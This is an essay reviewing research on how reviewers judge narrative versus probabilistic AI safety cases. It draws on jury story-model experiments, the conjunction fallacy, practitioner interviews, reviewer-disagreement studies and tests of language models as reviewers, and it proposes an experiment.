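The model also predicts that jurors will be more confident the more coherent their story is and the better it fits the verdict, and less confident if a rival story is also coherent. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, add that confidence also depends on how much of the credible evidence the story explains. They conclude that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and to the strength of the reasoning that connects evidence to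 conclusions, both of which safety reviewers need to check.

The first support for the model came from interviews. In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) asked people from jury pools to decide a case individually. People who chose different verdicts had built different stories, but they understood the verdicts in much the same way. But they might have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it.

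A memory experiment showed that people form these stories without an interviewer's prompting. The researchers turned a real trial over a killing into 119 statements. As OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) recounts, participants read the statements, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's story than those who had voted not guilty. They also falsely remembered reading more statements that fitted that story. The experiment did not establish whether participants formed the story before or after they reached a verdict.

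### The same evidence in two orders

In an experiment published in 1988, Pennington and Hastie varied how easily mock jurors could construct each side's story. The jurors listened to a recording of 50 prosecution statements followed by 50 defence statements. Each side's statements came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the trial. The jurors then chose a verdict of murder or not guilty.

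| Share of jurors who chose murder | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same 100 statements, but the conviction rate was 78% when only the prosecution had story order and 31% when only the defence had it. According to Get Revising's *Pennington and Hastie order of testimony*, a set of student revision cards, the participants were 130 paid university students, or about 32 per group. With groups of that size, chance could easily explain the difference between the other two groups' rates, 59% and 63%, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 31% and 78%.

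OnFiction reports that presenting evidence in story order also made people more confident in their verdicts. How strong one side's case seemed depended on the order of both sides' evidence. This fits the prediction that people are more confident in a story when they have no good alternative.

The experiment is good evidence that an easily constructed story can cause a verdict. Jurors convicted 78% of the time with one arrangement of the evidence and 31% with another, although both contained the same facts. That difference cannot be justified, though chronological order may have helped some jurors notice a real connection. The experiment cannot show which group judged the case best, because there was no correct verdict to compare them with.

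In later experiments, Pennington and Hastie had some participants judge the whole case at the end and others give a judgement after each block of evidence. Only the end-of-case judgements followed the story model. People who judged block by block behaved more as if they were adjusting a running opinion. A reviewer who records a judgement on each claim in a structured argument is doing something similar. This format might therefore weaken the influence of the overall story, although the experiments did not test that. Reviewers could also still adjust their opinion too much or too little at each step.

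### Equal probabilities, different verdicts

In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Suppose a bus damages a car, nobody can identify the bus, and one company owns 90% of the buses in the area. When researchers put cases like this to people, most said the company should not be liable, according to a post on Oxford University Press's blog. The example comes from a real lawsuit, which failed.

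The psychologist Gary Wells studied this reluctance in 1992. Lawyers call a figure like the company's share of the buses "naked statistical evidence", because it describes a group and nothing else connects it to the particular event. In some of the cases Wells presented, such statistics gave an 80% chance that the defendant was responsible. In others, evidence that was 80% reliable, such as an identification by a witness, pointed to the defendant. People gave about the same probability in both but were much more willing to find against the defendant when they had the identification. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, call this the Wells effect. Wells also found it among experienced trial judges.

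The effect matters for probabilistic safety cases because a reviewer might accept a developer's figure of 95% and still refuse to approve the system. An experiment that recorded only the reviewer's confidence would not detect the refusal.

Wells proposed that evidence affects a verdict only if people's belief about what happened changes their belief about the evidence. If another company's bus hit the car, the witness must have been wrong, but the first company's share of the buses is the same whoever was responsible. Niedermeier and colleagues explored whether verdicts depend instead on how easily people can imagine that the defendant is innocent. When the only evidence is the share of buses, people just have to picture a bus from another company, but when a witness has identified the bus, they must also picture the witness making a mistake.

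Both explanations are psychological and leave open whether the reluctance is a mistake. Ross, a philosopher, points out that scholars have offered many accounts of why people might be right to hesitate. Some argue that a false identification needs an explanation, such as poor light or a lie, but a bus turning out to belong to the minority does not. Others consider the effects of a general rule. If courts decided 100 such accidents on the 90% figure alone, the largest company would pay for all of them, including about 10 that it did not cause. Its rivals would never pay and so would have less reason to drive carefully.

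The law review article *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues the opposite, that statistics alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction. This position has the advantage of consistency. A court that rejects a sound 90% statistic but accepts a witness who is right 80% of the time will make more mistakes in the cases it decides, at least if the figures are accurate and mistakes in either direction count equally.

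For AI, a comparable argument would be that 95% of earlier models caused no serious harm, so the new one has a 95% chance of being safe. A reviewer has good reason to ask for more evidence. The new model may be more capable than the earlier ones, which would make their record a poor guide. A reviewer who accepted this argument would also approve every new model, because the argument uses no facts about the model itself. A test that a dangerous model would probably fail is more useful, even if it leads to the same 95%.

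The past record still belongs in the assessment as a starting probability. Statistics are also more directly relevant when the claim is about a rate. If a developer claims that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, a large, representative sample of requests is the right evidence, because the reviewer doesn't have to decide what happened in a single case, such as which bus was involved in an accident. A reviewer who is reluctant to rely on statistics can also ask for another test before deciding, which a jury cannot do.

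### Detailed scenarios that seem more likely

The conjunction fallacy is an error in judging probability, whereas in the Wells effect people accept a probability but do not act on it. People who commit the fallacy rate the more detailed version of an account as likelier. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known demonstration. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

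Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. When Tversky and Kahneman hid the two statements in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, compared with 89% of students with no background in statistics. When people rated the two statements directly, the error rate was 82% among undergraduates and 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

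Professional knowledge didn't prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. In one problem, the patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Most physicians ranked the two symptoms together above paralysis alone. Across five such problems, they made the error 91% of the time. Nearly all the physicians who were asked said they had understood that a patient with one symptom might also have others, so misreading probably doesn't explain the error.

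In these examples, the extra detail misleads because it resembles what people expect of the person or the disease. A detail can also mislead by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., who had been picked at random for a health survey. When asked which was more probable, 58% chose "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "he has had a heart attack". In another version, the man over 55 was someone else, a Mr G., and the error rate fell to 29%. Age explains the heart attack only if both facts are about the same man, so the causal link seems to have produced about half of the errors.

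The experiment closest to a safety assessment involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, contrary to the conjunction rule.

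Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Similarly, a reviewer sees only one version when a developer submits only a detailed explanation of why its model is safe. The reviewer could write down the claim without the details, estimate its probability separately, and ask what evidence supports each added detail.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that thinking in scenarios favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. People tend to underestimate an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. The shutdown argument that Barrett and colleagues annotated is a plan with a series of likely steps, and it reads as one clear story even though the ways it could fail do not form one.

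### Whether better wording removes the error

Tversky and Kahneman found that small changes in wording could make people less likely to judge a combination of two traits more common than one of the traits alone. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students made this error by giving a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When other students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the error, and only 11% did when they also estimated how many men were over 55.

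The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that the remaining errors came from the word "and". In "we invited friends and colleagues", "and" covers everyone in either group, so "bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone who is a bank teller or a feminist. Kahneman disagreed, and the two designed new experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman asked different groups how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. Some descriptions used "and are", which Hertwig expected to remove the ambiguity.

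Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates out of 100:

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, one unrelated category added | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
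| Mellers and colleagues, nothing added | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five categories added and ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, nothing added | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's wording removed the effect in only one of the three original experiments, in which each person judged only one description. The larger replication used the same design and found the effect with both wordings, at about half a standard deviation. Ambiguity therefore explains little of the result for Linda.

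The effect depends on the story, though. Both teams also described James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, and asked how many men like him were "Republicans" or "Republicans and artists". The original experiments gave mixed results. In the replication, the estimate for "Republicans and artists" (15.2) was no higher than the estimate for "Republicans" (18.4). Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so their 85% is not an estimate of how often people misjudge a typical scenario.

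Frequencies worked well in the health survey because each student answered both questions and could see that one group of men was part of the other. They worked less well in the Linda problem, where each person saw only one description. So writing "3 in 100 deployments" instead of "3%" is unlikely to help a reviewer much by itself. The safety case should also show the larger group, for example by stating how many deployments would suffer any attack before stating how many would suffer one by a particular route.

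### Anecdotes against statistics

Communication researchers have compared stories and numbers more directly. In a typical experiment, some people read about one smoker who developed lung cancer, while others read what share of cancer deaths tobacco causes. The researchers then measure each group's beliefs, attitudes or intentions. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such experiments, do not show that stories generally persuade people better than numbers do.

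A 1997 meta-analysis by Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories. A more recent analysis of 65 direct comparisons with 13,113 participants found almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.016 between type of evidence and persuasion (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045).

An average effect near zero can conceal opposite effects on different outcomes. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), Zebregs and colleagues analysed each outcome separately and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on intentions. If reviewers respond similarly, numbers would matter more when they judge whether a claim is true, and stories would matter more when they decide what to do about it. This is only a guess, because intending to stop smoking is very different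 from deciding to approve a model.

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, as with a severe threat or a danger to their own health. Statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low, for example when the issue affected other people. AI safety reviews don't fit neatly into either category, because the harm could be catastrophic but the reviewer is doing a job and may feel no personal threat.

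The effects are also small. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (2015) combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of 0.063 between narratives and persuasion, or about 0.4% of the variation in outcomes. Audio and video narratives had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. The print result is more relevant here because safety cases are mostly written documents.

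Newer findings are also mixed. In *The persuasive effects of narratives*, Ma and Nan (2025) examined 30 systematic reviews and found an overall advantage for narratives, but mixed evidence when narratives were compared with statistics. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that narratives in environmental messages increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act. Statistics changed attitudes only under some conditions, and had more effect when they concerned the local area.

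The finding about risk shows that stories do not always help the developer. A vivid account of an AI agent deleting a customer's files could make a reviewer too cautious, and a neat explanation of the safeguards could make the reviewer too trusting. In both cases, the reviewer needs to know how often such events happen.

The persuasion studies are less relevant to narrative safety cases than their titles suggest. Their "narrative evidence" is usually one person's experience, and their "statistical evidence" summarises many people, so the two messages contain different information. A narrative safety case, by contrast, can include every test result that a probabilistic argument contains. The studies are therefore a better guide to how reviewers might react to an incident report than to whether they would prefer prose or probabilities. The experiment on the order of trial evidence is more relevant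 to the effect of a connected account, because it kept the facts the same.

### From the jury box to a safety review

Pennington and Hastie expected people to rely on causal explanations whenever the evidence is extensive, incomplete and interdependent, and they named engineering as one such field. They did not expect this in routine decisions, where an experienced person recognises a familiar pattern. A review of a new AI model fits these conditions well, since the evidence is incomplete and reviewers have few past cases to recognise. But their own experiments had covered only legal decisions, and for medicine and economics they relied on other researchers' work, including studies of physicians thinking aloud.

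Experts may also structure their explanations differently from novices. In the research on economic reasoning that Pennington and Hastie discuss, novices explained events by what people wanted, as in an everyday story, while experts used a network of causes and effects, such as the influence of interest rates on the deficit. A safety engineer might likewise think about how faults spread through a system, while a less technical reader thinks about whether the company is honest. Either explanation could be coherent but wrong, and different evidence would expose the mistake in each.

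The two settings differ most in what people can do with the evidence. The mock jurors heard a recording once, in a fixed order, and had to choose a verdict. Safety reviewers may have weeks with the documents, and they can put events in order themselves, return to a test report and ask the developer what is missing. The order of presentation should therefore matter much less to them than it did in the 1988 experiment.

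People still think in stories when they work from written documents. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a study in which 20 students read about a civil lawsuit and thought aloud as they decided whether the defendant should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative summary of the evidence, three organised their thinking by the legal requirements, and two fitted no category. All of them had the judge's instructions in front of them while deciding, but only one fully considered every requirement. A reviewer with a list of criteria could also neglect some of them, so it helps to require a written answer to each.

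Extra time may even favour stories. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that people recall anecdotes more easily than statistics, which can bias their beliefs. A reviewer who read the test results three weeks before the final meeting may remember the developer's explanation better than the failure rates. The reviewer could solve this by rereading the documents.

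Trial judges probably resemble safety reviewers more than jurors do, because they have training, experience and a written standard to apply. In a pilot study of four judges and two cases, Hastie and Pennington found that judges also built stories, but spent much more time than jurors on witnesses' credibility and the links between evidence and conclusions. The judges knew from the start what each verdict required and looked for evidence on those points. They often decided by comparing the case with an earlier one, which AI reviewers can seldom do. Four judges are too few to show how much expertise helps, and Hastie and Pennington suspected that a well-formed narrative may sway judges too.

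A trial also has an opposing side, whereas a safety review often begins with only the developer's account. In the 1988 experiment, conviction rates were most extreme when only one side's evidence was in story order. When both sides' evidence was in story order, the rates were about the same as when neither side's was. This suggests that a second team should use the same evidence to write the best connected account it can of how the system could cause harm. The account has to be serious. Hastie describes research by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) in which mock jurors who heard a weak defence convicted more often than those who heard none. By the same logic, a safety case that lists a few weak objections and easily answers them could leave a reviewer more confident than one that lists no objections.

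## What people who review safety arguments say and do

The mock jurors and students in those experiments had never judged a safety argument. People who do so for a living seldom calculate probabilities. They say they gain confidence by discussing a case with colleagues and looking for reasons to doubt it. The few tests of how well this works suggest that two competent reviewers can read the same argument and find mostly different flaws.

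### How nineteen practitioners gain confidence

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. They had invited 29 people from their professional networks, of whom 25 replied and 21 qualified. The participants averaged 16 years in system assurance. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had written them. Nine had worked on cases for the car industry, more than for any other industry.

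One interviewer asked everyone the same questions and followed up on their answers. Two analysts separately labelled each passage of the transcripts with up to three topics, such as "defeaters" or "more work", then met to discuss their differences. Their labels agreed 57% of the time before meeting and 97% afterwards, while random labels would have agreed about 2% of the time. A topic counted for a participant only if both analysts had settled on it.

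| How participants gained confidence in a case | Number out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Raising and answering defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists, often drawn from a standard | 9 |
| Checking each reasoning step | 5 |
| Considering who had done the work | 5 |
| Quantitative methods, on a real system | 2 |

Most of these figures are minimums, because the interviewer asked an open question and people mentioned what came to mind. The last figure is more reliable because the interviewer asked everyone directly about quantitative methods.

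Participants used "review" to mean very different activities. One thought a big open discussion between the authors and several reviewers was the best way to gain confidence. Another worried that the profession relies too much on peer review. The five who checked each reasoning step asked whether the sub-claims supported the claim above them, and contrasted this with reviews that look only at spelling, notation or style. A coherent story probably has the most influence in less thorough reviews, because a reviewer who skips the steps has to judge the case as a whole, as the mock jurors who followed the story model did.

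Fourteen participants used the results to communicate with others, such as their organisation's decision makers. Only six said they had used them to help decide whether to deploy a system. Nobody asked the participants whether a good story had ever swayed them, and they may not have noticed if one had.

### Arguing against one's own case

One participant's team had been writing a safety case for every release of its product. When the team argued against its own case for the first time, it found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed. It could fix some of them immediately, but about a dozen had no easy fix.

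This is the most striking report in the interviews, because the earlier cases had covered the same product without exposing the problems. It fits the worry about confirmation bias that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and others have raised. But it is one person's recollection, and a fresh review of another kind might have found some of the same problems.

Participants who used defeaters mostly valued them, but they did not know when to stop looking for more. Established methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which works through the ways each part can fail, include rules for when to stop. Participants also disagreed about whether to leave answered defeaters in the finished case. Keeping them records the problems and their solutions, but readers unfamiliar with the method may take them as admissions of weakness.

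Authors can often reword a positive claim as a defeater and then answer it, which makes a case look more thorough than it is. Three participants judged confidence partly from ratios, such as the number of defeaters to the number of claims. By a measure like that, a developer that answered 40 out of 40 trivial objections would look better than one that answered nine out of ten serious objections and admitted the tenth was still open.

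Some organisations look for defeaters once and others do so repeatedly, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). A later paper by the same team, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), reviews 46 papers and concludes that researchers have mostly studied how authors use defeaters while writing a case, and have overlooked their use in reviewing a finished one. It proposes a standard record of who raised each doubt, why it mattered and how the developer answered it. Outside reviewers of AI safety cases would gain a lot from such a record because they usually receive a finished document, but nobody has yet tested the format with users.

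### Why most of them distrust numbers

Thirteen of the 19 participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive opinion. Diemert and colleagues also recorded how much each person knew about them:

| Experience of quantitative methods | Negative | Positive | None or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of them | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Knew of them but had not used them on a real system | 11 | 0 | 2 |
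| Had used them on a real system | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all the critics were therefore judging methods they had never used on a real system. They may still be right, since some had tried small examples, and Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples give good grounds for avoiding many of these methods. But the interviews are much better evidence of the methods' reputation than of what happens when a team uses them.

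The only supporter was the participant whose team had found the 25 problems. This participant had used a Bayesian method and found that experts give more useful assessments when they react to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one, than when they have to produce their own. But people often adjust a given figure too little, so the starting figure can influence the result.

**Unreliable inputs.** One participant doubted that people who understand a process well can turn that understanding into a number. Another asked whom to trust if two assessors chose totally different figures. These are good objections to calculating a precise overall confidence. Suppose an assessor gives seven necessary and independent claims a confidence of 0.95 each, but the right figure for each could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.98. The overall confidence, which is the product of the seven figures, could then be anywhere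 from 0.48 to 0.87.

The objection is a weaker reason not to state the figures at all. A reviewer who writes "the evidence is adequate" has made the same uncertain judgement as one who gives a probability, and two reviewers can both write "adequate" while thinking of very different probabilities. If one writes 0.9 and the other 0.5, they at least know that they disagree and can look for the reason.

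The number of inputs is a more practical problem. One method that Diemert and colleagues describe requires four numbers for each item at the bottom of the tree and three for each claim above. A safety case for the Large Hadron Collider has about 500 items and claims in total, so it would need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers, too many for anyone to consider carefully. A developer could avoid this by giving numbers only for the few claims that matter most and are most in doubt.

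Some participants argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Engineers rightly trust numbers in much of their work, so a manager who knows little about safety cases may trust an unfounded confidence figure too. Without that figure, the manager would have to find another way to judge the case.

Gohar and colleagues recognise this danger in their catalogue of bad safety arguments, which includes "pseudo-precision" among its defeaters. In their example, someone declares a drone safe to fly because the forecast gusts are 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18. But an unfounded sentence such as "Extensive testing shows that the risk is low" sounds just as certain, and it is harder to prove wrong. The interviews cannot show whether readers trust an unfounded number more than an unfounded sentence; that would take an experiment. An author who uses numbers can reduce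 the danger by giving a range and saying where it came from.

**Defence before a regulator.** One participant imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident its system would not harm anyone. The regulator would ask for proof, and the company would have to defend its mathematics. But a regulator should also ask for proof when a company calls its system "acceptably safe". If the company cannot explain why it chose 86% and not 60%, the regulator has learned something useful about the case.

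The participant still had a point, because a regulator could easily mistake 86% confidence in a claim for a 14% chance of harm. Ten participants also said that the results of quantitative methods are hard to interpret. Diemert and colleagues ask whether 0.82 would be enough to deploy a system and, if not, whether 0.87 would be. AI developers have no threshold to meet, so a company that publishes a figure invites criticism that a competitor can avoid by writing "high confidence". This gives developers a reason to prefer words even when a reviewer would learn more from a number.

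Another participant said that quantitative methods compress a lot of very uncertain information into a number that isn't worth the effort. This objection is a good reason not to send a decision maker the number alone, but it is weak when the number accompanies the argument, because the reader can still see all the detail.

### How the use of prose has changed

Safety cases used to be mostly prose. Diemert and colleagues compare their results with earlier surveys, including a 2012 survey of 52 practitioners by Nair and colleagues. Few of those practitioners used graphical notations such as GSN, and most preferred text, though they were interested in better ways to structure a case. In 2022 Almendra and colleagues surveyed 31 practitioners and researchers, of whom 52% used GSN and 26% used textual narratives. By 2024, 17 of Diemert and colleagues' 19 participants had used a structured notation.

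In 2018 Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine experts, who valued assurance cases as an easily understood way to communicate and organise their thinking. The experts' biggest difficulties were the size of the cases and keeping them up to date, and they also found it hard to manage uncertainty and confidence. These findings help explain why structured notations appealed to practitioners, but they do not show how many used them.

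The shift towards structured arguments is probably real, but the surveys cannot show how large it was. Diemert and colleagues asked which formats people had ever used, so someone who drew a single GSN diagram years ago counts the same as someone who uses GSN every week. They also recruited through their own contacts, who may favour structured arguments more than most engineers do.

Thirteen of the 19 participants had used narrative formats, and 11 of those had also used structured ones. Four participants criticised structured notations, and one complained that the extra symbols distract from the premises and the reasoning.

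### Whether reviewers find the same flaws

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested reviewers' work more directly in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Two of them separately read three real safety cases and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on which of the marked passages were real fallacies. They judged only the arguments, not whether the systems were safe.

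| Safety case | What they read | Flaws reviewer A marked | Flaws reviewer B marked | Flaws both marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the reviewers marked 29 different flaws, but only four were marked by both. They differed partly because the case repeated one faulty inference 15 times, and reviewer B marked every instance while reviewer A stopped after the first few. Counting that inference once lowers their agreement to one flaw out of 15, because all four shared flaws were instances of it. Each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous, but they chose different passages.

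They agreed more about large gaps. Both objected that the whole-airspace case used the safety of each region as evidence that the entire airspace was safe, but didn't cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Developers could make the same mistake in an AI safety case by testing several AI agents separately and then claiming that they are safe together.

Many of the other flaws involved evidence that looked relevant but did not support the claim. For example, one claim in the first case was that there was enough evidence that the training for flight crews was valid. Only one of the four premises given for this claim was about validity. The other three were that various parts of the training had been specified. A reader who wants to know whether someone has thought about training would find this reassuring, and would have to compare each premise with the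 exact wording of the claim to notice the problem.

Both reviewers found the prose case the most compelling, and it had the fewest reported flaws. Its authors may have reasoned better, or flaws may be harder to see in prose. Three cases on different subjects by different authors are too few to show which. Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement between reviewers, and with only two reviewers, one of whom had more training in logic, the exact figures matter little. But the experiment shows that one careful reviewer can miss most of what another finds.

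The researchers used the results to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check. The list includes mistakes with numbers, such as "faith in probability", and anecdotal arguments, which show that a claim holds in some circumstances but not in general. The researchers left out wishful thinking and deliberate deception because they did not expect to find them in safety arguments. That expectation may be too generous for AI, where the company that writes the safety case often wants to release the model soon.

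Experts also disagree about the quality of objections. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed how two safety experts had rated 171 defeaters, or objections, that a language model wrote against safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. The experts gave each defeater separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered.

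The researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 and was lowest for explanations of why a flaw mattered. For the cruise control, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 of these explanations (56%), when chance would have produced about 57%. They differed on nearly half, but kappa somewhat overstates the disagreement because both experts gave most explanations the top score, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

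If two experts disagree this much about whether an objection matters, a company could get a more favorable review by choosing its reviewer. It would be safer to have several people review a case separately before they discuss it. A group that starts with an open discussion may never find out what its quieter members would have noticed.

### Prose against GSN at a space agency

Kakimoto, Kawaguchi and colleagues ran the closest thing to an experiment on formats (*Explication and evaluation of general safety requirements using GSN*, 2016). They asked 20 engineers at JAXA, the Japanese space agency, to find and correct mistakes planted in a fictional hazard report for a cargo spacecraft. Ten engineers used the usual safety requirements, written in prose, and ten used a GSN version.

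One requirement is that a computer must start up in a "known, safe state". An engineer could read this to mean that the system must be safe once startup is complete. The requirement was also intended to mean that the system must be safe during startup, and the GSN version included this as a separate goal.

| Result | GSN group | Prose group |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
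| Average time, with a limit of 40 minutes | 38.4 minutes | 33.7 minutes |
| Correlation between score and self-rating, finding errors | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| Correlation between score and self-rating, correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The GSN group scored 26% higher than the prose group and took 14% longer. The score difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but another table gives the GSN group's average as 2.78, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The prose group rated its own performance higher than the GSN group did. Within the prose group, the engineers who thought they had done well had not generally done better than the others.

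This could be a serious problem for safety reviews, because a reviewer approves a system when they feel sure enough that it is safe. One possible explanation is that a short requirement in prose seems complete, so readers do not notice what it leaves out. But with only ten people in each group, the correlations are very rough, and only the correlation of 0.66 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the format. The researchers had added information to the GSN version, including experienced engineers' interpretations from earlier projects, and a prose version with the same additions might have worked just as well. Both groups reviewed the same document, and only the requirements they checked it against were presented in different formats. So the result supports giving reviewers explicit criteria, but it does not show that they judge a safety case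 better when its author draws it as a diagram.

### Language models as reviewers

Because human review is slow and inconsistent, researchers have tried using language models. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Lutz and two colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether GPT-3.5 could find the same defeaters as human analysts. The researchers gave the model 67 claims, one at a time, from the Large Hadron Collider case and a case about a small drone's battery. The analysts had found 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half, partly matched more than a third and missed 17 (14%).

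The defeaters the model missed tended to question an unstated assumption. For instance, one claim described how the collider's protection system would respond to the loss of a particular signal. The analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not generate this defeater. This weakness matters a lot in a safety review, because a coherent account can make its assumptions seem too obvious to question.

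The model also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the drone analysts had missed, including that the drone might have to keep dodging birds. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched. The researchers did not report what share of its suggestions were useless, so the test does not show how much time a reviewer would lose sorting through them.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review whole cases. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each model reviewed four published assurance cases against four criteria: whether the links between claims and evidence were clear, the structure was correct, the wording was complete and unambiguous, and the argument was convincing. The study used three styles of prompt and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

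The models' average ratings looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), but the models hardly agreed on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Four cases are too few for precise figures, but the averages clearly weren't similar because the models agreed on which cases were good.

All four models sometimes reported problems that did not exist. In a case for a pain-relief pump, two goals had the same label, and Gemini reported that neither had any supporting evidence, although one did. All four also missed some goals that had no support. One researcher rated every review for usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5. When the models were given step-by-step instructions, their average ratings ranged from 1.55 to 3.5 for checking structure and from 2.7 to 3.55 for judging whether the argument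 was convincing. The models were thus more useful for checking the form of a case than for judging its reasoning, which is the harder part of a reviewer's job.

Yu and colleagues had no set of known flaws to compare the reviews with, so their ratings measure how helpful the reviews seemed to one person, not what share of the real flaws the models found. Rohlinger and colleagues built an automatic rater for defeaters. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms, was 0.84 out of 1. But they trained it on defeaters that the two human experts had scored the same, so it can copy experts' judgements where these are clear but is little help where the experts disagree.

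Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. It is less clear whether they would resist a persuasive but flawed account, since none of these tests presented the same argument in more and less coherent versions. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) also notes that bias in automated evaluation has received little attention. AI developers have another reason for caution, because the model reviewing a safety case could be the model the case is about or a closely related one.

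### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given reviewers the same AI safety case in narrative and probabilistic form. In the nearest work, Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, studied whether the notation influences the structure of an argument, and Kakimoto and colleagues varied the requirements that reviewers worked from. Their method of planting known errors would suit the missing experiment well, because the researchers would know which errors were there and would not have to rely on experts who disagree about what counts as a flaw.

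A good experiment would use four versions of each case: prose without numbers, prose with confidence figures, a tree without numbers, and a tree with the same figures. This would separate the effect of structure from the effect of numbers. Before the experiment, readers who are not taking part in it should list every fact they can find in each version, and the researchers should revise the versions until the lists match except for the figures.

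Half of the cases would contain a serious flaw. In the cyber example, the developer says that its testers kept improving the model's instructions until the model's score stopped rising. The researchers could attach a test record in which the score was still rising when the testers stopped. The developer's account would read just as well, so only a reviewer who compared it with the record would notice the flaw.

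Each reviewer would read four different cases, one in each version, two of them flawed. They would then record:

- how probable they think the top-level claim is
- whether they would approve the system
- which flaws they found, and why each one matters
- how well they think they did.

The researchers need both of the first two answers because of the Wells effect. They also need the sound cases, because without them a reviewer who rejected every case would look excellent.

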